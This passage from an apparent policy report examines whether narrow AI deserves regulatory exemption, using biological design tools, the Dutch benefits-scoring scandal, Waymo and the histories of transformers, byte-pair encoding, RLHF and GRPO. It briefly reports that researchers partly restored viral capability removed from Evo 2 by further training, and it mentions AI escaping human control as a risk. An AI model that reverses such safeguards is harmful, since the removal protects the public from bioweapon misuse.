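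Half of the tools got neither rating, so even in biology it would be wrong to treat every narrow system as dangerous. But precautions depend little on how dangerous a tool is. Of the 13 tools rated most worrying, 8 (61.5%) were fully open source, and across the whole set, a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how easily people could get hold of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards, and that protections for specialised tools tend to lag behind those for general-purpose AI.

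A computer design is still far from being a weapon. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which researchers showed that a new, AI-designed human pathogen worked. Laboratory skill is a barrier. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 general language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. But in a 2026 study of biological tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both studies tested general models, so they provide little evidence of what an expert could do with a specialised tool.

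At a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants worried that general models make biological knowledge available to more people, while others worried that specialised tools increase what skilled people can achieve. Somebody who believes that only novices are dangerous will therefore want to regulate general models, while somebody who worries about a well-equipped laboratory has more reason to regulate specialised tools.

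The two worries are also starting to merge. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers general AI agents that can choose and run biological tools themselves. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects scientists to ask an agent questions, and the agent to run a set of narrow tools and explain the results in ordinary language. If a regulator left a tool alone because only a few hundred specialists could operate it, that reason no longer holds once an agent can operate it for anyone.

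Technical safeguards have had mixed results. The developers of Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA sequences, left out viruses that infect humans, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further on data about those viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) therefore proposes controlling the riskiest data and leaving the vast majority of biological data open, partly because biological data takes money and expertise to produce, while AI is becoming easier to use. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen their orders. A RAND report covered in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) calls the risk potentially catastrophic yet manageable and lists nine strategies for reducing it. Controls on data and DNA orders would apply whether a design came from a narrow tool or a general one.

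For a little over a year, the US government had a rule that singled out biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting requirements for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but put the threshold at only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The larger version of Evo 2 shows how much difference this makes. It has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. If each letter counts as a token, the usual rule of thumb gives

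6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is more than twenty times the biological threshold, but only about a fiftieth of the general one.

President Trump revoked the order, including its biological threshold, on 20 January 2025. California's frontier law later adopted the 10²⁶ figure without a lower one for biology. The old biological threshold was crude. It would have covered some harmless models and missed small dangerous ones, including the model in Urbina's experiment. But it was based on the correct premise that a narrow model can deserve attention at a scale where a general model doesn't.

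### A benefits score and a driverless car

Most harm from narrow systems is more ordinary. The Dutch Tax Administration used a risk-scoring system to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found that the system had used applicants' nationality as an indicator of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

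Few tasks are narrower than giving an application a score. But a high score could lead to an investigation, and under the rules of the time a small paperwork mistake could cost a family a whole year's benefit. In the wider scandal, officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud or ordered them to repay sums they couldn't afford, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Harsh laws, officials and courts caused much of the harm, so nobody can say exactly how much was due to the scoring system. The same system could have done far less harm if a high score had led to a phone call instead of an investigation.

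A simple accuracy test might not have revealed the problem. An evaluator would have had to compare how the system treated Dutch and foreign applicants. That is quite easy for a system with one output, but somebody has to require it. The EU now lists deciding who gets public benefits as a high-risk use, so narrow systems like this one are due to face stricter rules.

Driverless cars are also narrow in that they only drive, although they can encounter almost anything on the road. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

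In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and *Carscoops* reported that one still had no fix.

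The good record and the ban are compatible. When a human driver misreads a road closure, only that driver makes the mistake, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a weakness in one may be a weakness in all of them. The average over 270 million miles can be good even if the whole fleet handles a rare situation badly. The state could respond to the particular problem by closing freeways to Waymo's cars and leaving city streets open, without deciding whether driving is one task or many. If an exemption for narrow AI had displaced such road rules, the state could not have done this.

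### What predicts harm

For accidents and ordinary mistakes, a rough formula covers most of these cases:

expected harm ≈ number of uses × chance of a harmful error per use × severity of the error

A chess program may make millions of bad moves, but the severity of each is practically zero. In breast screening with a specificity of 98.5%, about 1,500 of every 100,000 women without cancer would get a false alarm, and a missed cancer is far worse than that. Scale can make even a tiny error rate matter. If a driverless car service gave half a million rides a week and caused a serious injury once in every million, somebody would be seriously hurt about every two weeks. (The number is invented, but it shows why a regulator would care about a rate that looks negligible for a single ride.)

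The formula has no term for breadth of task. Breadth mostly affects how well anyone can estimate the terms it does have. Researchers knew how people would use the mammogram reader, counted its mistakes and understood how a mistake would harm a patient. A general chatbot might draft a birthday message or advise somebody about chest pain, and its developer can't know in advance how often each will happen. So narrowness is better evidence that a regulator can measure the risk than that the risk is low.

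Breadth does add some risk of its own. A system that people can use for anything will probably be used in at least one sensitive field, such as assessing loan applications, while a phrasebook is unlikely to be. The formula also doesn't cover a system that escapes human control. If that is the main worry, generality and autonomy are part of the hazard, and Aguirre has good reason to base his tiers on them.

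Deliberate misuse also has to be assessed differently, because a system can cause harm while working exactly as designed. The risk depends on the worst thing a capable user could do with the system, how many people can get it, and what other obstacles they face. A chess program is low-risk even though anyone can download and use it, because the worst they could do with it is cheat at chess. Some biological tools are widely available and could help a capable user cause serious harm, so safety depends heavily on the difficulty of laboratory work.

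## Which general AI methods began as solutions to one task?

Two methods used in today's language models, the transformer and byte-pair encoding, became important through work on machine translation. Other well-known examples are less clear. Researchers first tested learning from human preferences on video games and simulated robots, but they always meant it to be a general method. Warp specialisation, a programming technique used in training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, came from outside AI.

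### The transformer

Attention was a translation technique before the transformer existed. Early neural translators were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and had to pack it into a fixed-length list of numbers. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let such a network look back at all the source words while it wrote each word of the translation. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), Luong, Pham and Manning tried a version that looks at only a few source words at a time, which scored 5.0 BLEU points higher than systems without attention.

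Vaswani and colleagues kept attention and removed recurrence. Suppose their network's query for the word "it" matches the keys of three other words with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two-thirds of the new information about "it" comes from the first of those words. Dividing the scores by √d_k keeps them from growing with the length of the queries and keys. Without this division, nearly all the weight could fall on one word, and the network would learn very slowly.

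The network runs eight of these comparisons, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. One head can track grammar while another links a pronoun to what it refers to. With a single head, the translator scored 0.9 BLEU points lower than with the best number of heads.

In a recurrent network, information from the first word of a 50-word sentence goes through 49 steps to reach the last. Attention connects any two words in one step, and a GPU can compute all the connections at once. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sentence's length, from 2,500 for 50 words to 10,000 for 100. Attention also ignores word order, so the input must include a code for each word's position.

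The design beat earlier systems at translating into both German and French, scoring 41.8 BLEU on French. It was built for translation, with an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. In early 2018 a Google team that was generating Wikipedia-style articles dropped the encoder and joined the source and output into one sequence. Later that year Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, used a decoder alone for OpenAI's first GPT model. Without the encoder, the translation network became a language model, which can learn from any text by predicting the next word and doesn't need pairs of matching sentences.

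The transformer could spread to other tasks because it needs only a sequence of items, each represented by a list of numbers. The items can be words, notes or patches of an image. In 2020 another Google team got good results in image recognition by cutting pictures into small squares and treating the squares like words. Vaswani and colleagues had already written in their paper's conclusion that they planned to apply the design to images, audio and video.

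### Byte-pair encoding

Language models read text as pieces called tokens, and byte-pair encoding is one way to choose those pieces. *A New Algorithm for Data Compression* (Gage, 1994) presented it as a way to make computer files smaller. The algorithm finds the most common pair of neighbouring bytes, replaces it everywhere with a byte that the file doesn't use, and repeats. In Gage's example, ABABCABCD becomes XXCXCD when X replaces AB, then XYYD when Y replaces XC. The program compressed files about as well as LZW, a popular method of the time. It compressed more slowly, but needed only about 550 bytes of memory for data to expand a file.

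Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, used the algorithm for a different purpose, translation. Neural translators could typically handle only 30,000 to 50,000 words, but the team's German training text contained 1.75 million different ones, many of them compounds. A human translator who has never seen the German word for "health research institutes" can still work it out from its parts, and the researchers wanted a network to do the same.

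This version of byte-pair encoding starts with single characters. It merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new symbol, then the next most common, and stops after a chosen number of merges. Given the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it produces the pieces "low" and "er", which together form "lower", a word not in the list. On the German text, it cut the vocabulary to 63,000 pieces and made the text 12% longer. Splitting everything into single characters would have made the text five and a half times as long.

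The team reported gains of up to 1.1 BLEU points for German and 1.3 for Russian over a system that looked up rare words in a dictionary. The German gain came from a rival scheme in the same experiments, now largely forgotten, which split rare words into pairs of letters. Byte-pair encoding gained only 0.5 points in German, so anyone choosing by the main German score would have picked the rival. Byte-pair encoding did better on rare words, with an F1 score of 41.8%, compared with 40.5% for the letter pairs and 36.8% for the dictionary system.

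The first GPT model used byte-pair encoding with 40,000 merges. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, made the method more general for GPT-2 by starting from bytes, as Gage had. Starting from every character in the world's writing systems would have taken more than 130,000 symbols before any merging, but there are only 256 possible bytes. With 50,000 merges and one special marker, they give GPT-2 a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which can represent any text.

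Byte-pair encoding depends only on how often symbols occur next to each other, so it could move from compressing files to splitting German compounds and then to processing nearly everything people write. A University of Washington course now teaches it as the universal method for learning tokenisers of this kind. Because the algorithm doesn't distinguish punctuation from letters, it wasted tokens on variants such as "dog." and "dog!" until the GPT-2 team added a rule against merging the two. The blog post *bpe blues* notes that GPT-2's tokeniser would work on data that isn't text, but handles English rather awkwardly.

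### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and learns to repeat whatever earns a high reward. Somebody normally has to write a formula for the reward, which is easy for a game with a score and hard for a backflip or a polite answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the reward from people's choices instead.

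The program acts, and a person watches two video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The program then trains on the predicted rewards, produces new behaviour, and the person compares more clips. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

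With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is about 73%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The program never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*. In the racing game *Enduro*, it did better than a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The comparisons had to continue throughout training. In a test where the computer made the comparisons from the game's true score, a program that received them only at the start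 sometimes learned to avoid losing points in *Pong* without trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method to text. People read four possible continuations of a passage and chose the best. The researchers started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and added a penalty for drifting too far from it:

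adjusted reward = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π and ρ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to that text, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for cheerfulness could start producing cheerful nonsense. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time.

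Summarising worked less well. With 60,000 comparisons, the models learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the article. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some of the people judging checked accuracy by looking for copied text.

In 2020, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models to write better summaries. It then applied the method to instructions of all kinds, and published the resulting InstructGPT models in 2022. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach.

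This history is weaker evidence against exemption than it looks, because the game-playing programs were narrow systems built to test a general method. Christiano and colleagues open with a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, and they end by hoping that powerful systems will one day serve "complex human values". *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) explains why games were convenient for testing. Atari games are varied, and each has a true score that researchers can use to check what a program has learned and to simulate a person's choices.

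### Group relative policy optimisation

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in February 2024 along with DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that uses less memory than the standard algorithm, PPO. PPO trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how well the model is likely to do, so that a correct answer to an easy question counts for less than a correct answer to a hard one. GRPO does not need this second network.

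GRPO replaces it with an average. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers, and the one correct answer earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from their rewards.

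DeepSeek's researchers used about 144,000 maths questions, with 64 answers to each. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

GRPO's formula isn't specific to mathematics, since it needs only several attempts at the same task and a score for each. Within three months, DeepSeek was using GRPO to train DeepSeek-V2, a general chat model, and it then used it for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, simple rules checked the answers to maths questions, and tests checked computer code. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The last stage of training for R1 itself added everyday requests that have no single correct answer. For those, DeepSeek took the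 rewards from models of human preference, combining two methods with very different origins.

DeepSeek first used GRPO to train a maths model, but the work drew on general AI research. DeepSeek built the maths model on a language model for programming and derived GRPO from PPO, a general reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017. Developers later used GRPO to train general models.

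### Self-play with search

AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind described in 2016, played only the board game Go. It chose moves by growing a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, it explored the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result so far of the continuations that begin with that move, and P is a neural network's estimate of how promising the move is. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. A promising move that the program has hardly tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks as the program explores it.

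The first AlphaGo relied heavily on knowledge about Go. Its developers trained a network on about 30 million positions from human games until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. They then improved it by having it play against itself and used those games to train a second network to estimate who was winning. The program won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0.

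DeepMind then removed this knowledge in stages. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It still relied on the fact that rotating a Go board doesn't change the value of a position. That isn't true in chess, because pawns move only forwards. AlphaZero dropped that assumption and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with one algorithm. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 and lost 6.

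AlphaZero still had the rules of each game built into its search. MuZero, in 2019, learned to predict what would follow from each move and searched through those predictions. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games without being given their rules.

Relatives of these programs have since searched for faster ways to multiply matrices and for proofs of mathematical statements. The full method has worked less well with general language models. DeepSeek tried tree search while developing R1 and reported that it failed. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model can choose among tens of thousands of tokens at each step. DeepSeek also couldn't train a model to judge half-finished answers well enough. So self-play with search became general in that it works on many problems with a clear result, but unlike the transformer,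 it did not become a standard part of chatbots.

### Warp specialisation

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The oldest is warp specialisation, which it credits to a 2014 paper by Michael Bauer, Sean Treichler and Alex Aiken. That paper describes Singe, a compiler that turns descriptions of combustion chemistry into fast GPU programs.

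A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps. Programmers usually make every warp do the same calculation on different data. This approach suits combustion simulations poorly, because they involve many chemicals and reactions that need different calculations. The Singe compiler gave different warps different jobs and had them signal to each other when their results were ready. The code it generated ran up to 3.75 times as fast as earlier, already optimised GPU code.

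Before his work on combustion, Bauer and other colleagues had used warp specialisation in 2011 in CudaDMA, a library for GPU programmers in general. In it, some warps fetch data from memory while the rest calculate. Combustion was therefore an early, demanding use of the technique and not its original purpose.

DeepSeek-V3 contains many "expert" subnetworks on different machines, so DeepSeek had to constantly move tokens between GPUs to reach the right experts. It set aside 20 of the processing units on each GPU for this traffic and assigned sending, forwarding and receiving to separate warps. This technique could be carried over from simulating flames to training language models because it is a way to divide work on a chip, whatever the work is for.

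Warp specialisation is a good example of a method that crossed fields, but it gives little support for regulating narrow AI. Neither the library nor the combustion compiler was an AI system, so ending an exemption for narrow AI would not have affected either.

### Methods that stayed narrow

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997. It could examine up to 200 million positions a second and scored them with an evaluation function built into special chips. The function recognised about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on an open file or a trapped bishop, and gave each a value. The IBM team set many of these values by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

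Deep Blue, a narrow system, combined a method specific to chess with one that also worked for other games. Its evaluation of positions relied on features such as trapped bishops, which have no counterpart in translation or even in Go. Its search used alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. Programmers had used alpha-beta for decades and could apply it to any two-player game with a score for each position.

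Hand-designed image features are a less extreme case. In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs wanted to find pedestrians in photographs. They divided a 64-by-128-pixel window into small cells and recorded how strongly the brightness changed in each of nine directions within each cell. After adjusting for local contrast, they had 3,780 numbers describing the outlines in the window, which a simple classifier used to decide whether it contained a person. The method separated people from backgrounds almost perfectly on the standard test of the time, so Dalal and Triggs built a harder one.

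Other researchers soon used these features to find cars, bicycles and cats, because those also have typical outlines. But the features never spread beyond computer vision, and even there, neural networks that learn their own features began to replace them. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs had to recognise objects of a thousand kinds, the neural network AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry, which used hand-designed features.

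### Methods meant to be general from the start

Generative pretraining means training a model to predict text before giving it any particular task. In the first GPT paper, Radford and colleagues said they wanted "a universal representation that transfers with little adaptation to a wide range of tasks". They trained a transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then trained it further on each task, changing almost nothing in its design. The model set new records on 9 of 12 data sets. On a test of choosing the right ending to a short story, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5%. The model did worse than an earlier system on one data set, which had only 2,490 examples.

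The GPT-2 team (Radford et al., 2019) was just as open about its aims, complaining that existing systems were "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". The team trained its model on about 8 million web pages, chosen without any particular task in mind to avoid assumptions about what the model would have to do. A regulator who read either paper would have had no doubt that the researchers were trying to build general AI.

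Scaling laws are another method with general aims. They predict how a model's error will fall as it gets bigger and trains on more data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used this form in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by training many smaller models and fitting the curve to their results.

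A developer can use the formula to decide how to spend a fixed amount of compute. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase into larger models. Later researchers traced this advice to mistakes, including test models that were too small and a count that left out some parameters (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Hoffmann's team concluded that model size and data should grow together. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, did better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which took a similar amount of compute to train but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the data.

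Even these methods resemble earlier work on narrow tasks. Engineers had been building next-word predictors since the 1970s to help speech recognisers choose between words that sound alike. In 2017, researchers at Baidu found regular scaling curves in four tasks, including translation and speech recognition. The number of general methods that count as having begun in narrow work therefore depends on how far back one traces them.

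Some models also combine methods with narrow and general origins. The first GPT combined a general training goal with an architecture and a tokeniser that both came from translation. A year later, Ziegler and colleagues added a method for learning from human choices that earlier researchers had tested on Atari games.

### Why some methods travel

A method may spread to other tasks because it assumes little about its original one. A practical way to check what it assumes is to list what a new task must have before anyone can use the method on it.

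| Method | Early use | What a new task must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Translation | A sequence of items |
| Byte-pair encoding | File compression | Symbols, with some pairs that recur |
| Preference learning | Games and simulated robots | Results that people can compare |
| GRPO | Mathematics | Several attempts, each with a score |
| Self-play with search (AlphaZero) | Go | Known rules and a clear result |
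| Warp specialisation | Scientific computing | A calculation that splits into different jobs |
| Generative pretraining | Many language tasks | A large amount of text or similar data |
| Hand-designed image features | Finding pedestrians | Images of things with typical outlines |
| Deep Blue's evaluation function | Chess | A chess position |

The explanation fits the extremes well, since almost any data can be put into a sequence, but a method built around chess positions works only for chess. The best evidence comes from AlphaGo and its successors, because one company developed these closely related programs and removed one assumption after another. It first removed the human games, so the program no longer needed experts to copy. It then removed the assumption that the board is symmetric, as it is in Go, which allowed the program to learn chess, and later the built-in rules, which allowed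 it to learn Atari games.

Whether a method can be reused for other tasks also depends on where its knowledge of the original task is stored. A transformer trained to translate German stores its knowledge of the language in parameters learned from the training data, so anyone can keep the design and change the data. In preference learning, the knowledge comes from people's choices, and in GRPO it comes from whatever scores the answers. Deep Blue's knowledge of chess was built into its evaluation function, so removing that knowledge would have left almost nothing to reuse.

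But a method can make few assumptions about its task and still not become a lasting standard. Recurrent networks also need only a sequence, and researchers used them for speech, handwriting and translation before the transformer replaced them in most language work. The transformer's advantage was that GPUs could process all the words of a training sentence at once, and Gundlach and colleagues found that its lead over an older recurrent design grows as training compute increases. MuZero assumes less about its task than AlphaGo did, yet it is not a standard way to build chatbots. Dalal and Triggs designed image features that assumed little about which object they would be used to detect, but learned features still replaced them.

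A method's assumptions limit where people can use it, and its performance there, especially with more data and computing power, determines whether they keep using it. Byte-pair encoding was widely applicable and performed well enough to stay in use, even though its first gains in German were small. Hand-designed image features were widely applicable within computer vision, but people had to improve them by hand, while a neural network could improve by training on more pictures.

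These cases can't show how reliable the account is, because they are famous mostly for succeeding or failing in interesting ways. Many other methods must have assumed very little, worked badly and been forgotten. A method's assumptions are also easier to judge in hindsight. Gage's algorithm now looks like an obvious way to split text for a language model, but it took 21 years to become known as a way to translate rare words.

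The account fits methods from both narrow and general projects. Generative pretraining began with a general aim and the transformer did not, but they share the feature that lets them be used for other tasks. The transformer and Deep Blue's evaluation function both came from single-task projects at large technology companies, so a rule based on a project's purpose would have treated them the same, even though only the transformer was widely used for other tasks.

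## How much general progress came from narrow work, and could it have been foreseen?

Two of general AI's standard methods came from machine translation, but two famous cases can't show how often narrow work produces general methods. A fairer test starts from a list of methods drawn up for another reason. We can count the methods on one such list by where they began, and use a separate set of experiments to estimate how much the biggest ones mattered.

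### Ten methods by first use

The list is in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI. It covers 36 pretraining innovations, famous or not, that developers used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three earlier models that they build on. Barnett wanted to know how much compute it took to invent each one, so he had no reason to favour narrow or general work.

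Ten of the 36 methods date from before 2020. Barnett didn't record which task researchers first tried each method on, so this report groups the methods below by the experiments in the paper he credits for each. An asterisk marks a borderline entry.

| Method | Paper | First experiments | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialisation | Feb 2014 | Combustion chemistry on GPUs | Hardware |
| Byte-pair encoding | Aug 2015 | Translation | One task |
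| Transformer | June 2017 | Translation, with a test on parsing | One task* |
| AdamW | Nov 2017 | Image classification | One task* |
| SentencePiece | Aug 2018 | Translation | One task* |
| GPipe | Nov 2018 | Image classification and translation | Several tasks* |
| Tensor parallelism | Sept 2019 | Large language models | Language-model training* |
| ZeRO | Oct 2019 | Large language models | Language-model training* |
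| RMSNorm | Oct 2019 | Translation, reading comprehension, images | Several tasks |
| Line-level de-duplication | Nov 2019 | Web text for language models | Language-model training |

AdamW is an optimiser, SentencePiece splits text into tokens, and RMSNorm keeps the numbers inside a network at a steady scale. GPipe, tensor parallelism and ZeRO spread training across many chips, so they could also be listed under hardware.

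Four of the ten methods fall under "one task", but three of those four are doubtful. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) tested AdamW only on sorting small pictures into categories, where it cut the error rate by 15% compared with the optimiser it modified. The aim was much wider, to spare people from choosing a different optimiser for each data set. *SentencePiece* (Kudo and Richardson, 2018) likewise tested its tool only on translation between English and Japanese, but offered it for neural text processing in general. The transformer is doubtful for the opposite reason, because its inventors designed it for translation but also tried it on parsing.

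Between one and four of the ten methods came from narrow work, depending on what counts as narrow. Researchers tested three on a single task (byte-pair encoding, AdamW and SentencePiece) and designed two mainly for a single task (byte-pair encoding and the transformer). Only byte-pair encoding meets both conditions, while four methods meet at least one.

All four one-task methods are among the five oldest entries. Before 2018 there were hardly any general-purpose models to work on, so a researcher with a new idea about neural networks had to try it on translation, images or some other narrow task. Once large language models existed, researchers could experiment on those directly, and many of the 26 later entries came out of such work, including the Chinchilla and Llama 3 scaling laws. If this pattern is real, narrow work was a bigger source of general methods in the past than it is now, and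 its current contribution matters more for a new law, which can only affect future research.

Ten entries are too few to prove a trend, though, and Barnett left out everything after pretraining. His list therefore excludes learning from human preferences and GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for mathematics as recently as 2024. He also relied on models whose makers publish details, and he warns that developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations he found in DeepSeek-V3.

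He also credits each innovation to one paper and ignores the research behind it. Several later entries, such as rotary position embedding and grouped-query attention, modify the transformer, which was introduced for translation, so counting earlier research would give translation more credit. But some entries also build on general work. AdamW, for example, combines Adam, an optimiser for neural networks of all kinds, with a technique from 1988.

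### How much compute each method saved

A count gives AdamW and the transformer equal weight. Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each of a set of innovations had contributed to language models between 2012 and 2023. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that training with an old method takes compute C, and that a new method reaches the same performance with less:

compute needed with the new method = C / f(C)

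Then f(C) is the new method's gain. If the old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁷, the gain is 4. The gain is a function of C because a method may save more compute at one scale than at another.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. In a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped one component at a time for an older or rival version and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the gains were small. A newer way of coding word positions reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer formula inside the layers by 1.17. AdamW reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with the simplest common optimiser, but by almost nothing compared with Adam, the method it was meant to improve. RMSNorm was only 9% better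 than the version it replaced. By this measure, two of the ten methods in the table made little difference.

The gains also didn't multiply as expected. The separate results implied that the small modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing parts one at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributed.

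Even with generous allowances for methods they didn't test, these small-scale gains came to less than 100-fold. An earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, published in 2024, had put total progress over the period at about 22,000-fold. To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and fitted a curve to each family's best results:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

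L is the average prediction error, as in the formula from Hoffmann's team, and 1.9 is their estimate of the part that no model could remove. The exponent α sets how fast the removable error falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so a hundred times the compute cuts the removable error by about 35% for the transformer and 27% for the LSTM.

That difference looks minor, but it compounds. To keep up with a transformer that gets ten times the compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much, so the transformer's gain grows by a factor of

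10^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 2.4

for every tenfold increase. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, the researchers reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with transformers accounts for 352-fold, the better balance between model size and data found by Hoffmann's team for 3.7-fold, and the remaining changes for about 2.6-fold.

These gains multiply, so logarithms are the natural way to divide up the credit. (If two methods each give a tenfold gain, the total is a hundredfold, and each deserves half.) The transformer's share is

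ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 5.86 / 8.12 ≈ 0.72

or 72%. By the same calculation, the rebalancing of size and data gets 16% and everything else 12%.

### How far to trust the 72%

The experiments were tiny compared with the models they are meant to explain. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs no more than 20.5 million. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest run took around 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves are extrapolated to tens of thousands of times more compute than the experiments used. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A second version of this check gave a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. In every case, the switch to transformers and the rebalancing together made up most of the gain, so the ranking of the sources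 of progress is more reliable than the estimated size of their gains.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compared everything with a plain one-layer LSTM and excluded later improvements to recurrent networks. They point out that researchers have spent years learning how to tune large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. A series of ever larger transformers with "expert" subnetworks seems to improve by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays constant at 2.

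The study leaves out some kinds of progress. It included no experiments on training data, and in September 2026 Patel and Han published a discussion titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If that is right, the share due to architecture is smaller than 72%. The study also doesn't count methods that save time or memory without changing the arithmetic, such as warp specialisation, GPipe, tensor parallelism and ZeRO, although developers could hardly train today's largest models without some such techniques. It stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

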